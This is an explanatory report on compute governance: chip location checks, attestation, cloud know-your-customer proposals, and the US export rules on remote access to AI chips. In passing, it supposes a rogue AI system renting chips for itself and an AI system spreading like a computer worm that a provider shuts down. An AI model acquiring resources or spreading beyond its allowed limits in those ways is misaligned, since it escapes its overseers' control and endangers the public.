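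The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, told lawmakers in March that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalls Nvidia's staff privately saying "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, but Nvidia decided two weeks later to require its own tracking tool, which makes his account easier to believe.

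Nvidia has also objected to "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out any reading that would require one. Companies might not have to use signal delays either, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) also accepted regular on-site audits. Under another option in the draft, a US company that kept secure control of its chips could certify that none was missing, which would leave an outsider relying on the provider's own account again.

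Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving a US company's regional customers or an intermediary with ties to China. The GPU would send the same signal in either case. The chips that Alibaba leased from Megaspeed would have passed a location check as long as they stayed in their racks.

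### Proving what software is running

Confidential computing extends attestation from the chip to the customer's work. The processor and GPU run the program in a protected area and encrypt data that leaves it, so the provider's staff cannot read that data even though they control the rest of the server.

Before sending anything sensitive, the customer asks for a signed report with hashes of the software in the protected area. If the hashes match those of the expected program, the customer releases the key that unlocks the data. A hospital could use this to analyse patient records on rented GPUs without trusting the provider's employees.

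The customer can show the same report to a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more research, customers could use confidential computing to prove details of their work, such as whether they ran a particular safety test, without revealing their data or model.

A matching hash is only informative if someone trustworthy has examined the program it identifies. If that program is a standard software package for training AI models, the hash doesn't show what kind of model the customer trained. To prove that, the customer would need a narrower program that records and signs the relevant facts, and the regulator would have to approve it in advance.

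Attestation and confidential computing also offer weaker protection against someone who can open the server and work on it for weeks than against a hacker on the internet. If the owner extracted a chip's secret key, another computer could sign answers in the chip's place, including answers to a nearby landmark. This is a serious problem for export controls, because the suspected smuggler is often the person who has the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores a possible backup, which is to recognise a GPU by small physical differences in its hardware as well as by its key.

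### Comparing the tools

| Tool | Question it answers | Whom an outsider must trust | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use check | Are the goods there on the day of the visit? | The inspector, and the inventory list | In use, but officers are scarce |
| SOC 2 report | Did the provider's safeguards work? | An auditor whom the provider pays | Widely available |
| DORA audit | Can a financial firm depend on this provider? | The firm's own or pooled auditors | In force since January 2025 |
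| Attestation | Which chip is this, and what software did it load? | The chip maker | Built into recent AI chips |
| Signal-delay check | Is the chip within a certain distance? | The chip maker and whoever runs the landmarks | Early use, with no US legal duty yet |
| Confidential computing | Is a known program handling the data in private? | The chip maker and whoever reviewed the program | On sale for privacy, but experimental for oversight |
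| Compute provisioning audit | How much computing did each customer get? | The auditor, and the provider's customer records | Proposal |

The last tool, a compute provisioning audit, comes closest to checking the neocloud's claim about its 40 customers. An independent auditor examines how much capacity a cloud provider has supplied to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit's likely effectiveness as medium and consider it fairly intrusive. They would like BIS to accredit private auditors, who could do much of the checking that its own officers don't have time for, but no such scheme exists yet.

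An accredited auditor could compare the neocloud's customer records with its payments and capacity, and might find that all 40 accounts are genuine. But if one of the 40 is a reseller, the auditor can identify the reseller's users only if the reseller agrees or its contract with the neocloud requires it to share its records.

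## How can regulators reach large customers through their provider?

Resellers guard their customer lists, but a regulator can order a cloud provider to rent only to resellers that agree to check their customers and keep records. Governments often use private companies this way. Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to airlines, which have to keep passenger records, check identities and stop some people from boarding.

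The main argument for going through providers is that they are far fewer than their customers. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of a $180 billion world market for rented infrastructure, which serves millions of companies. An order to three providers therefore covers most of the market. Each provider already knows which customers use the most computing, so it can identify the few that interest the regulator and leave the rest alone. It can also refuse service or switch off a customer's machines, which a regulator can't do by itself.

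This argument is weaker for the largest training runs. Only a handful of companies can afford them, and regulators know most of those companies. A government could write to the developers directly, and there are probably fewer of them than the 209 GPU clouds that Nanos and colleagues counted. But a provider can give the regulator information to check against a developer's own account, and it may notice a company the regulator has never heard of.

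Refusing service also costs the provider money. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for its capacity at Colossus, and a provider would be unlikely to give up that much revenue on suspicion alone. A regulator that relies on providers to turn customers away needs penalties large enough to outweigh the lost business.

### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues propose that providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

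A securer protects the data centre, the network and the models stored there. Providers already do much of this because customers pay for it. US rules also require safeguards at data centres that hold medical records or weapons data. Heim and colleagues think the most advanced AI models may justify similar rules, since a stolen model could harm people other than its owner. The customer also has to protect its own access, because the provider's safeguards are little help if one of the customer's engineers gives away a password.

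A record keeper stores information about who used how much computing and usually releases it only in response to a warrant or other legal demand. Regulators could require automatic reports for a few events, such as a very large training run.

A verifier checks whether a customer's claims are true. It might confirm the customer's identity, compare a declared training run with the chip-hours on the bill, or check that a developer has a licence if the law requires one.

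A provider acting as an enforcer restricts or ends a customer's access. Heim and colleagues' examples include turning away an unlicensed developer and shutting down an AI system that is spreading like a computer worm. In their scheme, the provider takes only the actions that the rules set out in advance. But it still has to decide whether a customer has broken the rules, and it may have only a few measurements to judge from. If the law punishes a provider for missing a violation but not for cutting off an innocent customer, the provider will tend to cut off anyone who looks suspicious.

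### Egan and Heim's compute threshold

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed thorough KYC checks only for customers who use enough computing to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. They suggested a threshold equal to the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, which they reported had cost about $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold.

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 14 million hours to do that much computation, which would cost $38 million at October 2026 prices. The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would cut off any customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks.

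A customer with 512 H100s would get its first warning after about 19 months and reach the threshold after just over three years. By then it might have run thousands of jobs, all of them small. A provider therefore needs to count computing per project or over a limited period. Otherwise, it will eventually investigate many of its long-standing small customers.

The checks resemble a bank's. The customer would have to provide proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the names, birth dates and home addresses of its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. It would also explain in general terms what the computing is for. The provider would look into anyone the customer sublets to and report high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs could include unexplained funding, close ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing than today's best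 models need.

Egan and Heim recommend lighter identity checks for everyone else. They add that checking that a customer is a real legal entity could stop a rogue AI system from renting chips for itself.

They advise against a complete ban on Chinese customers. Under a ban, US providers could lose business and China could be encouraged to build its own computing industry, while KYC would let the government learn who uses the chips before deciding whom to exclude. That is a good reason to start with records, but only if officials act on them. Officials had suspicions about Megaspeed for two years before they put the company on the Entity List.

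### The US proposal of January 2024

The US government has come closest to this scheme in a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would implement two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks in the SolarWinds attack. It required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify foreign customers. According to Allison and Triolo, the work then stalled amid industry opposition. In October 2023, Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 added reporting requirements for AI training and duties concerning foreign resellers.

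Under the proposal, every US provider of infrastructure as a service would need a written customer identification programme. The provider would collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, payment details and login IP addresses. It would have to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the customer or substantially controls it. It would also verify these identities well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that they were true, and keep the records for two years after the account closed.

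A provider would still have to find out whether a new customer was American, but US customers owned entirely by Americans would be exempt from the remaining checks. A customer could therefore avoid those checks by convincingly posing as an exempt one. The identity checks would apply to accounts of any size, including free trials, so they would cover much smaller customers than the detailed checks Egan and Heim had in mind.

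The second part of the proposal would require a provider to tell Commerce within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's deal could lead to the training of a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, the report would have to give the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, the customer's security practices and any serious security breaches in the past four years. Allison and Triolo point out that a provider can see how much computing a customer uses but would have to rely on the customer's word for much of the rest.

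The proposal didn't say how large a model had to be. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately so it could update them as AI changed.

If a foreign person or country were repeatedly involved in cyberattacks from US clouds, the Commerce secretary could restrict or ban their accounts. A provider that broke the rule could face a civil penalty of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The second figure matters more for large customers, because a provider could be fined $380 million for an illegal $190 million training deal.

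BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies and cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The ranges are wide mainly because BIS didn't know how many companies resell computing. To get an upper limit, it counted every US telecommunications reseller, although it thought most sold no cloud services. It couldn't estimate the number of foreign resellers because providers don't disclose that information.

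The internet infrastructure trade group i2Coalition (2024) said it had "grave concerns" about the proposal, which it expected to harm internet companies, users who value their privacy, and US national security. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off US clouds but predicted that the rules wouldn't work.

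The proposed rule has not been enacted, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which removed the main basis for the training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers. The 2021 order could still support the identity checks, and the president renewed the national emergency behind it in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026).

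### How a flow-down clause works

The proposal is still the clearest example of a flow-down, a duty that a regulated company has to pass on by contract. Suppose a US provider rents 48,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to an AI company in Jakarta. Commerce can easily enforce its rules against the provider, but not against the two foreign companies. The rule would therefore make the provider put a clause like this in its contract:

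*The reseller will verify its customers, keep the records and report any large training run to the provider within 15 days. If it fails to do so, the provider may end this agreement.*

The reseller would then need similar promises from the Jakarta company, including one to disclose who owns it. If the Jakarta company signed a contract on 1 March for a large training run, the reseller would have until 16 March to tell the provider, and the provider would have until 31 March to tell Commerce. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 60 days on these chips, so if it started on the day of signing, it could be half finished before the government heard about it.

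If the provider learned that the reseller wasn't checking its customers, the provider would have to take steps to close the account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller hadn't fixed the problem. For the training reports, the provider would first ask for proof that the reseller had complied, then suspend service if the reseller still didn't comply.

The clause can fail at several points. The provider has no contract with the Jakarta company, so most of its evidence comes from the reseller. The reseller can have a good written programme and not follow it. Commerce could demand a copy of the programme within ten days, but the copy wouldn't show whether the reseller had checked this particular customer.

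A longer chain makes this worse. If the Jakarta company sublets half the chips to another firm, the provider finds out only if both the Jakarta company and the reseller report it. Ownership can also stay hidden. If five investors each own 20% of the Jakarta company, they all fall below the 25% test, and the provider would have to notice that one of them was in charge.

The final sanction, ending the contract with the reseller, is also blunt because it cuts off all the reseller's customers. The provider loses their business too, so both companies have a reason to accept a weak explanation.

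### Clusters, licences and warning signs

A California bill, SB 1047, would have put duties on anyone operating a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at the peak speed used above. A cluster of that size running at 40% of its peak could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years, give them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to promptly shut down the machines the customer was using. Unlike the federal proposal, the bill applied equally to American and foreign customers. This was closer to what Heim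 and colleagues wanted, because they thought the government should be able to spot dangerous projects at home as well.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. That is also a serious objection to any duty based on cluster size. California's next major AI safety law, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, regulates developers and leaves out SB 1047's customer checks.

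Export licences give a regulator a different kind of leverage, because the seller can't legally ship the chips until the government agrees. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on chip sales to China, uses this leverage to influence who gets remote access. It covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, with a limit of 21,000 on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For the H200, that is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. A second limit applies to how fast the chip can exchange data with its memory.

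BIS used to normally refuse licences to sell these chips to China, but it now considers applications case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The exporter must send BIS a description of the recipient's KYC procedures. It must also list any intended remote users who are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or seven other countries, including Russia and Iran. A recipient that rents out the chips must keep military and blacklisted users off them. It must also promise not to transfer the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of models trained on the chips to anyone not named on the licence unless BIS agrees.

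This flow-down runs from BIS to the exporter, then to the Chinese recipient and its customers. One unusual strength is that it covers the trained model as well as the chip. But after delivery the exporter can't cut off an unauthorized user, and BIS's main threat is to refuse the next licence. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of what applicants certify, but it will often have to check in China, where the Data Security Law forbids companies to give locally stored data to foreign law enforcement without the government's approval.

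Shipments to China can reach half of what the seller has shipped to US customers for use in the United States, so if those customers had received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000. BIS still normally refuses to let a Chinese company have the same chips in a data centre outside China, even though US officials could inspect some of those sites more easily.

BIS has also used warning signs, which it calls red flags, to influence companies without giving them a fixed procedure. In May 2025 it published guidance for companies that sell or ship advanced chips, listing signs including a buyer that entered the market only after the October 2022 export controls, an address that didn't fit the business, and a data centre that couldn't show it had enough power and cooling for the chips. In a separate statement the same day, BIS warned that companies may need a licence to supply a foreign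 cloud provider if they know it will train AI for a Chinese customer's military intelligence or weapons work.

A warning sign isn't proof, but a seller that ignores one will struggle to claim later that it knew nothing, because US export law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as a form of knowledge. Megaspeed, a newcomer whose Malaysian subsidiary was listed at a run-down storefront, would have matched at least two of the signs. But most of its $2 billion of Malaysian imports had probably arrived before BIS published the list. Smugglers can also use the list to avoid the signs, for example by registering at a more credible address.

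The European Union's AI Act instead regulates the company that develops the model. If training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

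A developer can't escape the Act by buying its own chips or switching providers. The EU can also ask about tests and safeguards, which a provider may know nothing about. But the Commission depends heavily on developers to calculate their own totals and report themselves. A provider's billing records could help it find developers that haven't reported. Heim and colleagues present their scheme as an addition to rules for developers.

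| Approach | Example | Who has to act | What triggers it | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and training reports | US proposal, January 2024 | US cloud providers and, through them, foreign resellers | A foreign account, or a foreign customer's large training run | Not adopted |
| Duties on cluster operators | California's SB 1047 | Operators of very large clusters | A customer with enough computing to train a covered model | Vetoed in September 2024 |
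| Licence conditions | BIS rule, January 2026 | Chip exporters and, through them, Chinese recipients | An application to sell H200-class chips to China | Took effect in January 2026 |
| Warning signs | BIS guidance, May 2025 | Companies that sell or ship chips | A suspicious buyer or data centre | Published as advice |
| Direct regulation | EU AI Act | Model developers | More than 10^25 FLOP of training | Has applied since August 2025 |

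### What has KYC achieved in banking?

Banks have had to report on their customers for half a century, so their record gives some idea of what to expect from cloud providers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that fighting financial crime cost financial institutions $40.7 billion in the US and $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022. The estimate covers much more than identity checks, and it comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which has an interest in the subject because it sells compliance services. But BIS's highest cost estimate for the cloud proposal is less than half a percent of the US figure.

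A regulator that relies on companies to monitor their customers also has to check that the companies do it. US regulators didn't enforce the reporting requirements for banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Much larger penalties haven't solved the problem. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said it had failed to monitor 92% of its transaction volume for more than six years.

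Banks that do comply can produce more reports than anyone reads. They must report cash transactions above $10,000, a threshold unchanged since the early 1970s. In a 2024 review, GAO found that law enforcement had accessed only about 5% of the reports filed over the previous decade. If the threshold had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $73,000 in 2023, and banks would have filed roughly 90% fewer reports. Unread reports can still become useful years later, when an investigator searches for a name. Even so, the low rate of use is a good argument for asking cloud providers to report a few very large training runs rather than every foreign account.

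The amount of crime these checks prevent is much harder to measure. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that the global system takes away less than 0.1% of criminals' money. Nobody knows how much money criminals really have, and the estimate leaves out crimes the checks deterred. Still, the share taken would be small even if the true figure were several times higher.

Cloud KYC would inherit the problem of hidden company owners. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for others. Nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification. Egan and Heim hoped that a US register of beneficial owners, which opened in January 2024, would make shell companies easier to detect. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the US from reporting to the register,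 so a cloud provider that wants to know who owns a Delaware company will have to find out for itself.

Banks have also responded to the risk of penalties by dropping whole groups of customers, a practice known as de-risking. GAO reported in 2018 that about 80% of banks near the US border with Mexico had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 over money-laundering concerns. Some of those customers may have been criminals, but others ran businesses that handled a lot of cash. Investigating a small customer can cost a bank more than the account earns.

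Cloud providers would face a similar calculation. BIS estimated that identifying, verifying and recording a customer takes 20 minutes on average. At a staff cost of $100 an hour, that comes to about $33, or more than three days' rent for a GPU at $0.43 an hour. A provider could easily decide that new customers from certain countries aren't worth accepting.

Cloud providers have the best chance of improving on banks' record when they check large customers. A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and few providers can supply them, whereas money can cross five borders in a day. A provider can also justify spending days investigating a customer whose bill will be $190 million. There is little reason to expect providers to do better than banks have at checking small accounts.

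### Developers that own their chips

Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, so no outside provider can check its work. Heim and colleagues reply that the law should treat a company's own laboratory as a customer. The company would then have to keep the same records as a provider and couldn't avoid the rules by calling the computing internal.

That would preserve the records but lose the independence that makes a provider useful. A company that verifies its own laboratory is reporting on itself and won't readily shut itself down. Egan and Heim also thought a US president might need a new order to cover companies that don't rent out computing. Direct regulation with outside inspections makes more sense for these developers.

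OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power, so the gap is smaller than it might seem. But it is also becoming harder to separate providers from developers. For example, a regulator would have to rely on SpaceX to check both SpaceX's own laboratory, xAI, and a competitor, Anthropic.

### Providers in other countries

The 2024 proposal covered US providers and, through them, their foreign resellers. BIS explicitly left out the foreign subsidiaries of US providers. A customer who disliked the checks could look for a provider in another country, and some companies warned Commerce that the US would lose business as a result.

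Egan and Heim say the US can threaten to withhold chips from countries and companies that refuse to cooperate. The November 2026 rule on remote access uses chip licences in a similar way. Egan and Heim would prefer an agreement modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards for banks and publishes a list of countries that don't meet them. The task force shows that governments can agree on common checks, but people still use shell companies to hide ownership decades after it began work in 1989.

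Allies may object to US companies collecting this information for the US government. Allison and Triolo mention French AI experts who warned President Emmanuel Macron that the American plans could expose trade secrets and "reinforce American dominance". They suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would then share selected information with each other. US cloud providers would confirm only that a customer had notified its government. This would keep sensitive details from the United States and still give each government some way to check its developers, but it would do little about a developer whose government wanted to help it hide.

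### Customers who stay below the threshold

Bank customers soon learned to split large cash deposits into ones of less than $10,000, a practice known as structuring. Congress responded by making structuring itself a crime. A compute law could likewise make it illegal to split a training run to avoid a check, even if each part was below the threshold. This would help prosecutors only after someone had discovered the scheme.

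Egan and Heim would make each provider responsible for noticing when one customer uses several accounts. This is feasible because the accounts may share a payment card or an internet address. To find a customer who splits work among ten providers, the providers would have to exchange information. Egan and Heim also propose rewards for whistleblowers, which may be more effective in such cases. Software can disguise a divided training run as ten ordinary jobs, but the engineers who run it will know that it's one project.

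### Thresholds that go out of date

A fixed threshold can quickly become too low. In 2023 Egan and Heim expected the computing used for leading models to double every six to twelve months, which would multiply it by 8 to 64 in three years. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running at 40% of their peak speed, those chips could do all the computing needed to train GPT-4 in about 12 hours. A threshold set at the amount used to train GPT-4 would now cover many customers who are far from the frontier.

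The threshold can also become too high. As developers find more efficient training methods, they can build a model of the same ability with less computing. So a dangerous model that once took 10^26 FLOP may later take a tenth as much and go unnoticed. Regulators would have to lower the threshold to keep track of a particular danger, even though raising it keeps the number of customers manageable.

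Egan and Heim therefore want officials and industry to review the threshold regularly, taking into account how well society can cope with the risks. The US proposal allowed Commerce to change its technical conditions by publishing a notice, and the European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold without passing a new law. But officials may leave a threshold unchanged even when they have the power to update it, as the $10,000 bank threshold shows.

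One of Egan and Heim's warning signs is a request for far more computing than the best current models require. This sign doesn't need updating because it is relative to the best models at the time. It would draw attention to a developer trying to overtake everyone else, but not to one repeating last year's largest training run, which may be just as dangerous as it was the first time.

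## What does the US remote access rule of November 2026 require?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent American chips that US law prevented it from buying. According to an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that its export rules didn't cover supplying computing power over a network, and confirmed this in 2014. Similarly, BIS didn't count letting people abroad use software on a US server as an export, as long as they couldn't download the software and didn't receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

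These opinions mattered little until companies began renting out thousands of AI chips at a time, because clouds had mostly hosted websites and office software.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and leaves the old opinions in place. BIS still doesn't require a licence for renting itself, but it now requires one for supplying chips to a data centre that will rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old exception but doesn't entirely overturn it.

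### Two earlier attempts to close the gap

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last week. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers, required licences for advanced chips worldwide and put new controls on the weights of some AI models. Industry and US allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that this left companies unsure which parts still applied, because some parts had put older BIS guidance into law. The November rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

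Congress tried a different approach with the Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in April 2025. The bill would let BIS license remote access, as it already licenses shipments. BIS could do so only after a finding that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate referred it to its Banking Committee, the last step listed in congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act*.

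The administration then acted by regulation. Its rule has an unusual origin, because BIS credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. BIS now has to interpret wording that it publicly attributes to others. (The rule refers to "super intelligence" where earlier ones had "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order changed the term. It covers the same chips.)

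### How the data centre licence works

The core of the rule is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A supplier needs a licence if all of these are true:

1. It exports advanced AI chips or servers containing them, sends them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
2. It has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that gives computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country.
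3. The computing power exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP.

The listed countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China. BIS will judge licence applications case by case.

A foreign company that builds servers with American chips, such as a Taiwanese company using Nvidia chips, has the same duty under the rule as an American one. Foreign products with only a small share of US content are often exempt from US export law, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption doesn't apply if anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

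The rule also covers changes after delivery. Suppose a neocloud in Osaka buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. The seller did nothing wrong if it didn't know about this plan when it shipped the chips. But the neocloud now needs its own licence, because changing how an item is used within a foreign country counts as a transfer under US export law. It would also need one if it had bought the chips second-hand.

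Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", meaning the US could withhold new chips from them. This threat matters more to a neocloud that plans to expand than to one that already has all the chips it needs.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media site. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could cover a lot of computing for a Chinese company with a popular app. But the same GPUs can also train a chatbot, and a provider that doesn't run the software itself relies heavily on what the customer says about how the GPUs are used.

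BIS issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public comments on it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, about a month before existing providers need their licences. BIS may therefore still be considering changes to the threshold when providers have to comply with it.

### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP (speed times bit length) is about 15,832. The number of H100s at the threshold is:

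12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. Including the rest of their servers and cooling, that many chips draw about 1 megawatt, less than half a percent of the capacity planned at River Bend. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough to reach the threshold.

At 40% utilisation for 90 days, 758 H100s perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations:

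758 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

At that rate they would need just over a year to reach the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about two years to match the computation used to train GPT-4. A Chinese developer that stayed below the rule's threshold would struggle to compete at the frontier but could still do useful work. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. The same training would take about five months on 757 H100s.

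TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long the customer keeps the chips. Read literally, the rule would cover a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for an afternoon but not one that rents 750 for a year, although the second could do about two thousand times as much computing. The advantage of measuring speed is that the rule also covers a customer who moves a large job from one provider to the next.

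Section 744.24 adds up the computing supplied at the same time across "linked data centers", which share work as if they were one facility. If a provider rents a Chinese company 500 H100s at each of three linked sites, the total is 23.7 million TPP and the provider needs a licence. If the sites aren't linked, they are counted separately, at only 7.9 million each.

Morrison Foerster suggests that providers with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but a provider could also redesign its network this way to stay below the threshold. The split would hamper large training runs more than the use of finished models.

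### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Goods already on their way when the rule took effect may qualify for a 30-day grace period.

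Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the US are exempt from this country licence, provided the supplier reports the shipments. Stan says the reports are monthly. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in Southeast Asia, because local competitors have to wait for BIS to approve chips that American companies can receive without a licence. From the reports, BIS also regularly learns where many of the region's chips go, but not who logs in to them.

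The country licence and the data centre licence can apply separately or together. This table gives hypothetical cases, assuming the provider isn't itself Chinese-owned.

| Data centre | Use by Chinese companies | Country licence | Data centre licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian neocloud in Johor | None | Needed | Not needed |
| Malaysian neocloud in Johor | 1,000 H100s | Needed | Needed |
| US company's site in Johor | 1,000 H100s | Not needed, if the supplier reports | Needed |
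| Japanese neocloud in Osaka | 1,000 H100s | Not needed | Needed |
| Japanese neocloud in Osaka | 500 H100s | Not needed | Not needed |
| Japanese neocloud in Osaka | 5,000 H100s for a shopping site's recommendations | Not needed | Not needed |
| US company's site in Texas | 1,000 H100s | Not needed | Apparently not needed |

The data centre licence applies only to someone who exports chips, moves them between foreign countries or transfers them within one. A US seller delivering chips to Texas does none of these things. This explains the last row, which is surprising because BIS says the licence applies to data centres "wherever located". ByteDance has already rented chips on American soil, and nothing in the licence's basic terms appears to stop it from doing so again. The Remote Access Security Act would deal with this more directly. According to the Institute for Security and Technology,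 the bill aims to bring some foreign access to computers in the US under export controls.

The rule also affects chip factories. US law presumes that certain advanced chips are for data centres unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, and the rule leaves fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer is in a country subject to a licence requirement. Without this change, a company that could no longer rent Nvidia's chips might have found it easier to have a foreign factory make chips of its own design.

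### What a provider has to find out

Suppose a neocloud in Johor orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller has 20 customers. Three of them are subsidiaries of different Chinese groups, and these subsidiaries will use 200, 250 and 310 GPUs.

Each of the three is far below the threshold, but together they use 760 GPUs, or just over 12 million TPP. It is unclear whether the neocloud has to add them up. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one passage to access by "an entity" and in others to supplying "companies". Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to a data centre's total, but also advises companies to comment on how the adding up works. A cautious neocloud will add up the usage of all its Chinese customers, so it needs the reseller's full customer list, which the reseller wants to keep secret.

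Next the neocloud has to find out where each customer has its headquarters, which may not be where the customer is registered, and then identify its ultimate parent. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the listed countries. This is broader than the test for the licence, which is based on headquarters and the ultimate parent. If a Chinese investor owns 30% of a customer, the neocloud is supposed to find that out, but it may still have to decide for itself whether the customer counts as Chinese.

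Joint ownership is harder still, because a customer may have no obvious ultimate parent if a Chinese company and a Singaporean company each own half of it. The Megaspeed case shows that even a clear share register can leave doubts about a company's ownership.

The words "to or for" extend the rule beyond the account holder. A Singaporean software company could log in, write all the code and train a model under contract for a client in Beijing. The neocloud would then be supplying computing *for* a Chinese company, and could only discover this by asking what the project is and who is paying for it. The word "indirectly" is also hard to apply. If a Singaporean company hosts a chatbot on the neocloud's chips and sells it to businesses in China, those businesses use the chips whenever they ask a question, but they never control a machine. It is debatable whether the rule covers this.

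The neocloud also has to keep checking who owns its customers. A Chinese group could buy one of them mid-contract, which could push the data centre over the threshold even if the chips and their users stayed the same. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) advised companies to expect stronger customer checks and to document individual transactions. The November rule gives them reason to do both before Congress finishes work on the bill.

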